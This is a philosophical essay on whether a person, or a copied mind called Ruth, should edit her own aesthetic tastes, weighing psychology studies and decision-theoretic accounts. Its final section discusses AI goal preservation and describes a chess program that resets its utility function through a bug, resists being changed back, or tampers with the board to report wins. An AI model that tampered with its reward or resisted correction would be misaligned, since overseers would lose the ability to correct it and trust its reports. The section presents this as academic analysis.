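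Fingerhut and colleagues concluded that people treat taste in music as part of the self, about as much as religion and politics. Music differed clearly from food, and the difference appeared again in a later study. But music did not differ reliably from hobbies or work, and coming to enjoy vacuuming scored slightly higher than changing political party. Only 27 people judged the change from classical to pop, and their answers varied widely. The average for a larger group could plausibly be from about 3.1 to 4.5, a range that includes the scores for both politics and religion.

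The averages are also close to the middle of the scale. A rating of 3.81 means something like "partly the same", so it isn't evidence that people think a new taste in music would make them someone else.

Another result fits less well with the idea of an aesthetic self. Fingerhut and colleagues also asked people how important the subject they were about to consider, such as music, was to them. People who cared more about a subject did not expect a change in it to alter them more. If taste in music is part of who people are when they live for music, they should have expected a bigger change in themselves than people who hardly listen to any. Perhaps they didn't because many were imagining a change from a taste they had never had. A lifelong punk fan, for example, had to begin by supposing that she enjoyed only classical music.

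### How far apart the tastes are

The second study tested whether a bigger change of taste has a bigger effect. Fingerhut and colleagues had 45 people rate how similar ten kinds of music were, and used the ratings to draw a map that placed similar genres close together. Another 364 people then each judged a change of taste from one genre to another.

| Change of favourite genre | Distance on the map | Average rating |
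|---|---|---|
| Country to classical | 1.30 | 4.09 |
| Punk to jazz | 1.15 | 4.08 |
| Punk to gospel | 1.47 | 3.94 |
| Pop to classical | 1.10 | 3.86 |
| Punk to hip hop | 0.65 | 3.82 |
| Country to folk | 0.31 | 3.04 |

The article's text gives the average for a change from country to folk as 4.96, but its table gives 3.04. Since 8 − 3.04 = 4.96, the figure in the text appears to have been calculated from the wrong end of the scale. Only the table's figure fits the conclusion that this change mattered least, because an average of 4.96 would mean that the smallest change in musical taste altered the self the most.

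Across the six changes, distance and average rating have a rank correlation of 0.83, which Fingerhut and colleagues took as support for their idea. Most of that support comes from the change between country and folk. The average ratings for the other five changes lie within 0.27 points of one another and did not differ reliably. Without country and folk, the correlation is 0.7, which could easily happen by chance with only five pairs. The study suggests that people discount a very small change of taste, but it doesn't show that the effect keeps growing as the tastes get further apart.

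There is only weak evidence that changes in musical taste matter because people lose friends over them. In the second study, people who expected a change to alter them more also expected it to affect their friendships more, but the correlation was modest (0.33) and did not reappear in the next study.

That third study, of 237 people, extended the question to pictures. Some participants saw a 1782 portrait by George Romney and a 1915 abstract painting by Kazimir Malevich, and imagined that their preference had moved from the first to the second. Their ratings averaged 4.58. Others only read a description of a move from traditional to abstract art, and their ratings averaged 3.68. Moves between distant kinds of music averaged 3.89. Moves between similar kinds averaged 3.26, which was not reliably higher than the 2.83 for food. The participants said that art mattered less to them than music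 or food, yet they gave art the highest ratings. They may have been applying a general belief about what sort of person likes abstract art rather than reporting an attachment of their own.

### Gaining and losing an interest

In the fourth study, 305 people imagined coming to care about something they had been indifferent to. Ratings averaged 4.65 for wanting to surround oneself with beautiful objects, 4.78 for wanting to experience more art, 4.60 for learning an instrument and dedicating one's life to music, and 4.17 for wanting to listen to music all the time, which was not reliably lower than the 4.60. All four averages were higher than the 3.46 for taking up hiking or video games. But Fingerhut and colleagues took the hobby ratings from their first study, which recruited participants through a different website, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the two groups.

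Ruth would be losing an interest. In a follow-up with 236 people that included some losses, people rated losing an interest much as they had rated gaining it. Losing interest in beautiful things averaged 4.69, while losing a passion for hiking or video games averaged 3.94. Nobody in these studies considered losing a love of nature, and it isn't obvious which of these it resembles more. It may be like losing a hobby for someone who walks to keep fit, but for Ruth, who pays to protect a forest she will never visit again, it would probably be more like losing an interest in beauty.

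### Pills, souls and old friends

An earlier set of experiments found little sign of an aesthetic self. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait and left everything else alone, and to rate how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%. Losing moral traits, such as empathy, averaged 60.7%. Losing the ability to appreciate art scored 38.7%, and losing enjoyment of rock music scored 29.3%, hardly more than losing enjoyment of a favourite food.

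In another of their experiments, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had not seen for forty years. They rated 56 changes in him by how much each altered his true self. Becoming cruel scored 70.6% and coming to like classical music 35.6%. Coming to hate gardening scored lowest, at 18.5%, below going colour-blind.

Tastes counted for more when 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave 4.67 to the claim that a man who had liked rap would still like it in the new body, almost the same as the average of 4.73 for moral traits. Hating broccoli scored 3.77, so a taste in music seems to have mattered more than a taste in food.

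The two teams used different methods, which could explain much of their disagreement. The Americans who rated the pills saw all 62 traits on one page, so they could compare enjoying rock music with being a psychopath. The Germans each saw only one change. Fingerhut and colleagues think that comparing traits made tastes look trivial, and that considering one change alone helps people imagine it vividly.

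Asking people to judge one thing alone can also mislead, because they decide for themselves what the scale means. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum reported that people who rated how large the number 9 is gave it a higher average than other people gave 221, presumably because the first group was thinking of single digits. Similarly, people rating a move from classical to pop may compare it with other changes of taste, while people rating a change of political party may compare it with other political upheavals. Their averages could then match even if everyone who saw both changes would agree that one was larger.

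Comparison can't be the whole explanation for the high ratings of moral traits. In their first experiment, Strohminger and Nichols also gave each person only one case. The 148 participants read about a man called Jim who had received a partial brain transplant, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average rating was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

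The two studies also asked about different kinds of moral change. Strohminger and Nichols asked about cruelty, honesty and conscience, while Fingerhut and colleagues asked about religion and party politics. A voter who changes party may be just as kind as before. The German results therefore put musical taste on a par with some strongly held beliefs, but not with moral character.

Strohminger and Nichols meant to study numerical identity, but their participants may have been judging qualitative identity instead. In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that people who call someone "a different person" often mean only that the person has changed a lot. Fingerhut and colleagues accept that their own results concern qualitative identity, and argue that this is what people usually care about.

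Other researchers have also found that people consider moral traits the most essential to who someone is, and Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues reported the same pattern in children aged eight to ten. But *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality only a little more weight than other traits, or no more. What people count as essential to a person may therefore depend on what they value, and perhaps lovers of music or nature would also give unusual answers.

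### Would people refuse the pill?

In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own traits, which is a little closer to a real decision than rating an imaginary change. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

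Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports how people ranked 19 traits from least to most fundamental. Reflexes ranked lowest, musical ability eighth from the bottom, and kindness highest. None of the traits was a taste, and a person can love music without being good at it. The most common worry about pharmaceutical modifications was that they would make people less authentic.

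If people think of a taste as fundamental, they may be similarly unwilling to let a drug alter it. But Riis and colleagues studied only improvements, and refusing to become kinder isn't the same as refusing to become less kind. They also found that the reluctance was easy to overcome. When advertisements presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people no longer preferred to improve the less fundamental traits. Ruth might likewise be more willing to use her switch if it were advertised as enabling her fundamental self.

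### A promise to the hawthorns

If a taste is part of who someone is, she may owe it to herself to keep it up. Kubala (2018), in *Grounding Aesthetic Obligations*, discusses the young narrator of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, who thinks he has such an obligation. About to leave the countryside for Paris, he hugs the hawthorns, weeps, and promises them that when he grows up he will leave the city on spring days to see the first ones flower.

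Kubala thinks the promise can bind Marcel, and that his obligation is to himself. He can't owe anything to the hawthorns, because nobody can wrong a bush. Nor does the obligation depend on beauty outweighing everything else, because later in the novel Marcel passes three trees that he feels he ought to stop for, even though he has a weightier reason not to spoil his friends' outing. The obligation comes from his practical identity, which is his sense of what matters most in his life or makes him the person he is, and he takes it on by making himself a promise. Someone with a different identity has no such duty, and a person can have one towards something ugly or trivial.

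An old objection to promises made to oneself, which Kubala traces back to Hobbes, is that someone who can release himself whenever he likes was never bound. Kubala replies, following the philosopher Connie Rosati, that changing one's mind is different from letting oneself down. Marcel lets himself down when he drives past the three trees still believing that he ought to stop, and he feels as though something in him has died.

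Cross holds a similar view and adds an account of why people make such commitments. A young punk who swears never to sell out wants to go on being someone who loves punk, and suspects that she might drift away from it. Her vow combines an intention with a second intention to maintain the first. She can release herself from it only after thinking seriously about punk's place in her life. Cross also compares two ways of abandoning a plan to watch Terrence Malick's demanding films. A man who gives in and watches a run of Nicolas Cage B-movies instead has reason to be disappointed in himself, but a man who decides on reflection that Malick is pretentious does not, even if he has misjudged Malick.

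The philosopher John Dyck objects that beauty can tempt people but never oblige them, because enjoying art and nature involves play and free choice. Cross agrees that nobody has to take on such a commitment, but argues that freedom of choice includes the freedom to bind oneself.

Both accounts treat identity as something people partly construct. *Aesthetic selves as objects of interpersonal understanding* goes further, describing tastes as things people can have "chosen, considered, cast aside". Frankfurt holds almost the opposite view, that a person's nature lies in what she can't cast aside. The paper's description also exaggerates how much control people have over their tastes. Mr. B. didn't choose to love Johnny Cash, and most people's tastes shift gradually without any decision to change them.

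Suppose a man promises himself at twenty that he will walk every June on the moor where he grew up. At forty-five he stands there and feels nothing. He no longer loves the moor, though he hasn't given in to temptation or changed his mind about what matters.

Kubala says that a person can't be obligated to attend to something he has no capacity to appreciate, but leaves open whether he must lack that capacity permanently or only now. If lacking it now is enough, the man's obligation ended when his love did, and his promise didn't protect him from what he feared most. If the lack must be permanent, he is still bound to go and look, since he might come to love the moor again. The second reading fits the purpose of such promises better. Cross could say that the man should have acted earlier, when he noticed that he was skipping his walks, and that he should now give the moor a fair chance before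 he releases himself from the promise.

Ruth's case is easier in one respect, because she still loves forests when she reaches for the switch. If she has committed herself to going on loving them and presses it on impulse to save herself some worry, she breaks that commitment. If she thinks about it for a year and concludes that forests no longer deserve their place in her life before she presses it, she has already released herself from the commitment and has no reason to reproach herself. The commitment doesn't protect the forests themselves, because the duty Kubala describes is to pay attention to a beautiful thing, and he treats any duty to preserve it as a separate matter.

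## By whose standard should a change of taste be judged?

Suppose Ruth has thought for a year and released herself from any commitment to go on loving forests. She still has to decide whether to stop loving them. The engineers now offer her a larger edit that would replace her love of forests with a love of invented scenery, such as glass coastlines and mountains that hum. She would then live among such scenes instead of walking in her simulated spruce woods.

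The table shows how much each life is worth to her, judged by her current taste and by the taste she would have after the edit.

| | A life among forests | A life in invented scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's present taste | 10 | 4 |
| Ruth's edited taste | 3 | 12 |

Each life is better by the standard of the taste that goes with it. If one taste were correct, Ruth could go by that one, but subjectivists think neither is, so on their view she needs some other way to choose.

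### Going by the taste she has now

Ruth should refuse if she judges by her present taste, since 10 is more than 4. People usually choose by their present tastes, but for some tastes this leads to silly decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recalls telling his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother jokingly asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. This is silly because he would no longer hate broccoli by then.

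Pettigrew also describes Erik, who can pay his pension scheme £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't then, so he shouldn't pay. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants this now but expects by then to prefer leaving the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign up anyway.

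Erik and Fernando both expect to disagree later with what they want now, but only Fernando should go by his present wish, because Erik's wish is, in Parfit's terms, conditional on its own persistence and Fernando's is not. Ruth's present taste should therefore settle the question only as far as her wishes are like Fernando's. Where they are like Erik's, her score of 4 for invented scenery matters no more than the brother's present disgust at broccoli.

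### Going by the taste she would have at the time

Ruth could instead score each life by the taste she would have while living it. The forests would then score 10 and the invented scenery 12, so she should accept the edit. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, defends this way of comparing lives as an account of what is good for a person.

One of Bykvist's cases, with some details added, concerns a man who can stay in the city or move to an island. If he stays, he will be indifferent to his life there, which scores 0, and would dislike life on the island, which scores −2. If he moves, he will like his island life, at 6, but will think city life would have been even better, at 8. He prefers the city whichever he does. On Bykvist's view, the island is still better for him, because he would like the life he had there (6) but be indifferent to the one he had in the city (0).

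Bykvist (2006) had already argued in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. His example was a person who will wish to be single if he marries and to be married if he doesn't.

Bykvist assumes, for simplicity, that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each life. But Ruth's edited life would include the years when she loved forests, and his comparison doesn't show how much weight those years should have. The comparison also concerns only what is good for her, so she could agree that the edit would be good for her and still refuse it for the sake of the trees in Karelia.

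Pettigrew worries instead that going by the taste held at the time makes it too easy to abandon one's values. His example is a person who can either reduce the oppression in her society or learn to approve of it. A milder example is a woman who lives on a treeless street and values her surroundings at 2. She would value them at 4 if she campaigned for trees, and at 9 if she trained herself to love bare concrete. By the taste she would have at the time, she should learn to love concrete. Giving equal weight to her past, present and future selves does not change the result, because concrete then averages (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3 = 4.3, and trees average 4. It is odd to say that she must learn to love concrete, even if doing so may be perfectly sensible, and that she would have to do the same with anything else she values if the numbers were similar.

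The comparison also assumes that Ruth's 10 and her edited self's 12 are on the same scale. Economists often measure how much someone values a thing by the risks she would take to get it. This method compares one person's desires with each other, but not with someone else's. One proposed remedy is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If forests were Ruth's best outcome now and invented scenery her worst, and the edit reversed them, then her unedited life judged by her current taste and her edited life judged by her new taste would both score 1.

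Comparing both tastes with something the edit doesn't change might work better. For example, each version of Ruth could say how many of Daniel's visits she would give up for a month in her favourite landscape. But this works only if both versions love Daniel equally, and judging whether they do again requires comparing two selves.

### Splitting the difference

Ruth could also take a weighted average of the two tastes. Let *w* be the weight of her present taste, so that the edited taste has the remaining 1 − *w*. If both tastes count in judging both lives, the scores are:

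keep = 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*)

edit = 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*)

She should keep her love of forests only if *w* is more than 0.6.

Pettigrew also recommends a weighted average, but he counts only the selves that would exist if Ruth made the choice in question. If she refuses the edit, the self who values forests at 3 never exists, so the 3 is left out. Bykvist's argument about lives never led supports leaving it out. Keeping her taste then scores 10 whatever the weights are, while the edit still scores 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*), because the Ruth who values invented scenery at 4 exists before the edit. On this view, she should keep her taste if *w* is more than 0.25.

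| Rule | Keep | Edit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste only | 10 | 4 | Keep |
| Taste held at the time | 10 | 12 | Edit |
| Equal weights, both tastes judge both lives | 6.5 | 8 | Edit |
| Equal weights, only selves that would exist | 10 | 8 | Keep |

The answer depends on the weights. Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks that people may care more about future selves who are more closely connected to them, and that sharing values is one such connection. He compares only the values that bear on the choice, so the edited Ruth would not count as close just because she still loved her brother.

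This helps with a problem with fixed weights. If Ruth always gave her edited self a weight of 0.1, the engineers could get her to accept the edit by making the new taste stronger. The edit would score higher than the alternative once her future self valued invented scenery at more than 64. On Pettigrew's view, a more extreme taste is also further from her present one, so its weight should fall as its score rises.

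But if Ruth's present self gets most of the weight because it makes the choice, the result will usually be close to what her present taste already favors. After the edit, the new Ruth could use the same method to justify never going back. Pettigrew doesn't want people to be trapped by their current values, but he leaves them much freedom in setting the weights.

Pettigrew's method can also give different results depending on how finely someone describes the options. In his example, a person is deciding whether to adopt a child. If the only options are adopting and not adopting, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the description distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted child, whom the parent would come to value differently, adopting scores 0. He proposes describing the options in so much detail that none of the person's past, present or future selves would care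 about anything further.

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) use similar weights to explain what people do rather than to advise them. In their model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to the worldviews she expects to have, compared with her current one.

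The idea implies that, with Ruth's numbers, someone who gives her anticipated taste a weight of more than 0.75 will accept the edit and someone less flexible will refuse, even if both love forests equally. So the people who change their tastes may not be those whose tastes were weakest. To test this, researchers would have to measure flexibility separately from the strength of a taste, because either could explain a refusal. The model also doesn't determine how flexible Ruth ought to be.

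### Where the 12 comes from

All these calculations assume that Ruth knows how much she would value a life she has never led. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

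Bykvist separates two problems that Paul raises. One is whether to consult the self before the change or the self after it. The other is that nobody can know beforehand what the new life will be like. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul says that because people don't know what the experience is like, they also don't know how it will change their preferences.

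That is true of parenthood, but less so of Ruth's edit. The engineers are changing her preference directly, rather than giving her an experience and waiting to see what it does to her. So they could tell her in advance how she will rank the two lives, even if she can't imagine what loving a humming mountain feels like.

If the engineers can't be so precise, Pettigrew suggests treating the future value as one more uncertainty. Suppose many copied minds have already made the same edit, and 60% of them came to value invented scenery at 16 and the rest at 6. Ruth's best estimate is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 6 = 12. She can calculate this without knowing what the new life is like.

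Paul objects that someone who bases a major decision on statistics about other people is alienated from that decision. Pettigrew replies that she uses the statistics only as evidence about herself. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that such evidence doesn't give Ruth knowledge, because she can't rule out that people like her respond differently. Perhaps most of those who made the edit had never cared much for forests. This is a good reason to look for better statistics, but as Pettigrew points out, a doctor choosing a treatment has the same problem, so it isn't unique to changes of taste.

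Paul proposes basing the choice on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Someone who has never tried durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can choose to try it just to find out. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters, including whether the fruit will taste good. Paul's approach suits durian better than Ruth's edit, because trying the fruit once doesn't commit anyone to eating it for life.

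Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. Ruth has felt wonder at unfamiliar places before, so she may know roughly what the new life would be like, and that may be enough to judge whether it is worth having.

### The student who does not yet love music

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to thinking of such changes as single decisions, because people often come to value something gradually, by working at it. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although it still tends to bore her. The student may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

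The student can't truthfully say she is taking the course because she loves the music. But she isn't taking it only for the chocolate or the grade, since she would be disappointed to finish with top marks and no love of music. According to Callard, she is acting on a value she grasps only partly, and she treats her boredom as her own failing. The standard she is trying to meet belongs to the person she hopes to become. Levinson's advice to trust good critics appeals to a wish for more rewarding experiences, which someone may already have. Callard's student is also trying to learn why these experiences are worth wanting.

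Callard's account gives a future taste some authority over a present one, but only when the person is already trying to acquire the future one. If Ruth had visited some invented scenery, glimpsed something in it and kept going back to see more, she would resemble the student. But she values invented scenery at 4 and doesn't want to value it more, so the account gives her no reason to accept the edit.

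An aspiring listener can also be mistaken. A man might spend ten years learning to love a composer whose music isn't worth the trouble. By the time he can judge, the training may have made him love it anyway.

### Being glad afterwards

Ruth might ask whether she would be glad she had made the edit. She would be, because she would then value her new life at 12 and her old one at 3. But she would also be glad if she kept her taste, because she would value her old life at 10 and the new one at 4. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh will regret either choice. She is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so that the book no longer met them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had.

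Approval afterwards is especially weak evidence when the change itself produced the approval. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. Some defenders of nudges say a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered approve of it afterwards, but a nudge that changes their values may also cause that approval.

In *Aesthetic Disagreement with Oneself as Another*, Tooming (2023) asks whether a person should doubt her present judgment because she used to disagree with it. He once admired the Swedish metal band Opeth because he found its songs intricate and majestic. He can still hear those qualities, but they no longer appeal to him. He knows the songs as well as he did then and is no better a judge of music, so it isn't obvious why he should trust his present judgment over his earlier one.

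Tooming's answer depends on what he calls aesthetic personality, a person's overall pattern of likes and dislikes. If someone's aesthetic personality is still the same, disagreeing with their past self gives them a reason to be less sure of their present verdict. If it has changed enough, they may treat their former self almost as another person and keep their present judgment. Tooming gives the example of Myisha, who loved classical music as a teenager and came to love ambient and noise music at college. She may dismiss her younger self's verdicts on classical music, even though she is no better at judging it now. *Intra- and Interindividual Aesthetic Disagreement* (2025) extends the idea to disagreements with other people, arguing that someone has grounds to revise a judgment when an equally competent person with much the same aesthetic personality disagrees.

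The art historian Ernst Gombrich is closer to what Ruth would be if she used her original switch. In his later years he could still judge paintings well but no longer enjoyed them. Tooming counts this as a change of aesthetic personality, so the older Gombrich could set aside his younger self's judgments.

So Ruth would still have to judge a small edit by her old taste, but not a large enough one. That may be a reasonable way to decide how confident she should be after the edit. But it would be a bad way to decide whether to make the edit, because she could avoid any objection based on her old taste by making a larger change.

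### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers have tried to settle such questions by asking what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid attention to those facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), asked instead what a fully informed version of the person would want her ordinary self to want. Another of his papers from that year describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead.

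This works well for tastes that rest on mistakes. If Ruth disliked invented scenery only because she wrongly thought it would give her headaches, learning the facts would correct her taste. But suppose she learns everything about both lives, including how happy she would be in the new one, and still loves forests. Her edited self could learn the same facts and still love invented scenery.

Bykvist explains why a person's preferences before and after a choice can differ even when she is well informed. What she wants still depends on her character, which the choice will change. He grants that information would settle cases in which someone wants something only if he will still want it later, as a bachelor may want to marry. But someone who wants to be honest in the future wants this even if he will by then be a liar who no longer cares about honesty.

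Railton's version has a similar difficulty, because Ruth has to say which self the adviser is a fully informed version of. A fully informed version of her present self might advise against the edit, while a fully informed version of her edited self might advise against undoing it. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single adviser could fully appreciate every life a person might lead, since a life feels different to people with different characters. The adviser might have to love forests to know what they are like for someone who loves them.

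Defining informed desires as desires for whatever is truly worth having would guarantee agreement, but as Bykvist points out, desires would then play no part in determining what is good for someone. Ruth would need to know which scenery is truly worth loving, and that was the dispute between Hume and the subjectivists.

### Ranking the rankings

Ruth could also ask which taste she would prefer to have. The economist Amartya Sen gave this kind of question a formal structure in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he proposed that a person can rank not only the options but also the possible orders of those options. Ruth could rank a forest, invented scenery and a car park in six orders without ties. She might prefer any order that puts the forest first to any that puts the car park first, and have no view about the rest.

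Sen was mainly interested in morality, but he noted that the same structure fits a person who says, "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". It also fits a concert-goer who wishes she cared about Schoenberg. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists could use information about such wishes to refine their measures of welfare, because it shows who people want to be.

Pettigrew gives two reasons why we can't always use these higher preferences to judge a change of taste. They often change along with the tastes they are about, so the edited Ruth might also be pleased that she loves invented scenery. And when a taste conflicts with a higher preference, it isn't obvious which should change. Pettigrew describes someone who enjoys a television talent show, wishes he preferred Handel, and hates himself for the snobbery of that wish. The viewer could train himself to like Handel, or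 he could drop the wish and enjoy his programme.

### Is a love of nature something people argue about?

In *Against Parsimony* (1984), Albert Hirschman used higher preferences to separate two kinds of change. Someone who used to prefer apples and now prefers pears has changed a taste, and nobody expects her to defend the change. But Hirschman thought a preference that people argue about, with others or with themselves, is a value rather than a taste. Values can change because someone reflects on them and decides she ought to want something else.

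Hirschman thought economists had missed this because they concentrated on tastes. For example, they tend to recommend reducing pollution by making it more expensive. He pointed out that a law against pollution can also change what people think of it, by marking it as wrong.

A love of nature is partly a taste and partly a value in Hirschman's sense. If Ruth came to prefer birch woods to spruce, Daniel would hardly ask her to justify it. But people do argue about whether a forest should stand or a valley should have a ski resort. Hirschman's distinction isn't perfectly sharp. People also argue happily about films and pizza toppings, and by his test Hume's preference for Milton over Ogilby would be a value. Still, it helps to ask what could count as a good reason for a change. A new liking for birch needs no reason beyond the pleasure it brings, so Ruth can reasonably judge that change by the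 taste she would have afterwards.

Her view that loggers should stay out of Karelia is different, because she could change it for a reason, such as learning that the local people badly needed the timber. The engineers' edit might also end her concern for the forest, but it would give her no such reason. The 12 would measure her enjoyment of the invented scenery, but it wouldn't show that she had been wrong to want the forest left standing.

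## Would a mind that could edit itself keep its love of nature?

Ruth has been asking which of her tastes should take priority. Researchers who study artificial intelligence have asked what a self-modifying mind would do. Such a mind, whether artificial or copied from a human brain, can directly rewrite its own preferences. The researchers usually answer that it would leave its goals alone. If they are right, a copied mind that loved forests should go on loving them for as long as it ran. The argument is reasonable, but it gives a mind more reason to go on wanting forests to exist than to go on enjoying them.

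### Why a mind would guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect its goals from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which covers the same argument, he imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would act against what it now wants. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist such persuasion.

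The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this reason goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. Ruth's worry that she would stop donating once she no longer cared is an example. The general argument has four steps.

1. An agent has a final goal, and whether it achieves the goal depends partly on what it does in the future.
2. It is more likely to act for the goal in the future if it still has the goal then.
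3. So changing the goal would make success less likely.
4. The agent decides while it still has the goal, so this counts against the change.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why a mind would use its present goal to judge a new one, with the example of a machine that cares only about making paperclips. If the machine considers caring about thumbtacks instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because paperclips are still all it cares about. Thumbtacks will usually lose. This predicts what the machine will do, but it doesn't show that Ruth would be wrong to give her future taste some weight.

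Bostrom applied the argument only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its other goals whenever it learns something relevant. The argument also gives Ruth a practical reason to keep her love of forests. She values the forests for their own sake, but she protects her love of them because it benefits them.

The argument also doesn't predict that an intelligent mind would come to love nature in the first place. Bostrom held that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He warned that a superintelligent machine need not share any of the values people associate with wisdom, among which he listed a taste for refined culture and for simple pleasures.

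### Three ways to score an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, and its utility function assigns a number to how well those goals are being met. The notation below is slightly simplified.

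- *u*ₜ is the utility function that the agent has at step *t*. It gives a score from 0 to 1 to a history, *h*, which is a record of what the agent has done and perceived.
- Each action has two parts, (*a*ₜ, *u*ₜ₊₁). The first is what the agent does in the world, such as giving money. The second is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that leaves itself alone chooses *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ.
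- *π* is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions.
- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much each step counts compared with the one before.

Every agent in the model adds up the scores it expects from each step *k*, starting with the present step *t*. What Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent adds up

*γ*ᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ),

which means that it scores each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards. The agents they call ignorant and realistic both add up

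*γ*ᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ),

which means that they score the whole future by the utility function they have now. These two differ in what they expect to do. The ignorant agent assumes that it will follow its present policy *π* for ever, even after an edit. The realistic agent expects its later selves to follow whatever policy the edit has given them.

Suppose each step is a year and *γ* is 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on then add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Ruth's present utility function scores a year at 0.8 if she is paying to protect the forest and 0.3 if she isn't. The edit would give her a new utility function that scores every year at 1, whatever happens to the forest.

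| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have by then | 8 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | By its present one, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 8 | 8 | Might do either |
| Realistic | By its present one, allowing for how the edit would change its actions | 8 | 3 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent edits because no other choice can score higher than 10. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program meant to win at chess. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move, and the command resets its utility function so that everything scores 1. The program then has no reason to play well, and may act only to stop anyone from changing it back. The ignorant agent scores both choices the same, so it has no reason to edit itself but may do so by accident.

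The realistic agent would not use the bug, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing as well as it can, every later version will also choose as well as possible by the original utility function. The agent may still make edits that do no harm by that standard, such as one that lets it think faster. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that Ruth would keep her love of nature if the forest doesn't need her money. Keeping that love and editing it would then both score 8, and a realistic Ruth could do either.

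Another gap in this model is that its utility functions score what the agent does and perceives. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard so that it reported wins. Ruth could likewise keep her love of forests unchanged and arrange to receive false good news from Karelia. Omohundro answered a similar problem by defining a goal in terms of what should happen in the world, not a number that the agent can change. That works for Ruth if her preference is object-directed.

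The theorem can't establish whether a copied human mind would be a realistic agent, because that is a question about psychology. The hedonistic agent's rule is close to Bykvist's, which goes by the taste a person has at the time, and people probably don't always use the same rule.

### Four things Ruth might want

Whether even a realistic agent keeps a love of nature depends on what its utility function contains. Ruth's love of forests could take at least four forms. In each, suppose that keeping the love uses money and computing power that could otherwise get her things worth 2 points.

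In one version, Ruth wants forests to exist. By her standard, the outcome is worth 10 if she keeps protecting them and 3 if she stops.

In another, she wants pleasure and doesn't mind where it comes from. Forests give her 10 points of it. She could get the same 10 from a plain grey wall if she edited herself to love looking at it, and a grey wall takes almost no computing power to simulate.

Or she may want forests only as long as she likes them. Her wish is then, in Parfit's sense, conditional on its own persistence. Assume she thinks a lapsed wish is no worse than a satisfied one, as most people think about thirst, so both outcomes count as 0.

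Finally, she may want to be someone who loves forests. In that case, loving them is worth 10 to her and not loving them is worth 0.

| What Ruth wants | Keep | Edit | Better by her present standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests to exist | 10 − 2 = 8 | 3 | Keep |
| Pleasure from any source | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 | Edit |
| Forests for as long as she likes them | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | Edit |
| To be someone who loves forests | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Keep |

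The pleasure-seeker still follows the rule about guarding final goals when she turns from forests to walls, because her final goal is pleasure. Forests were only a means to it, so she will take whatever source of pleasure is easiest to get.

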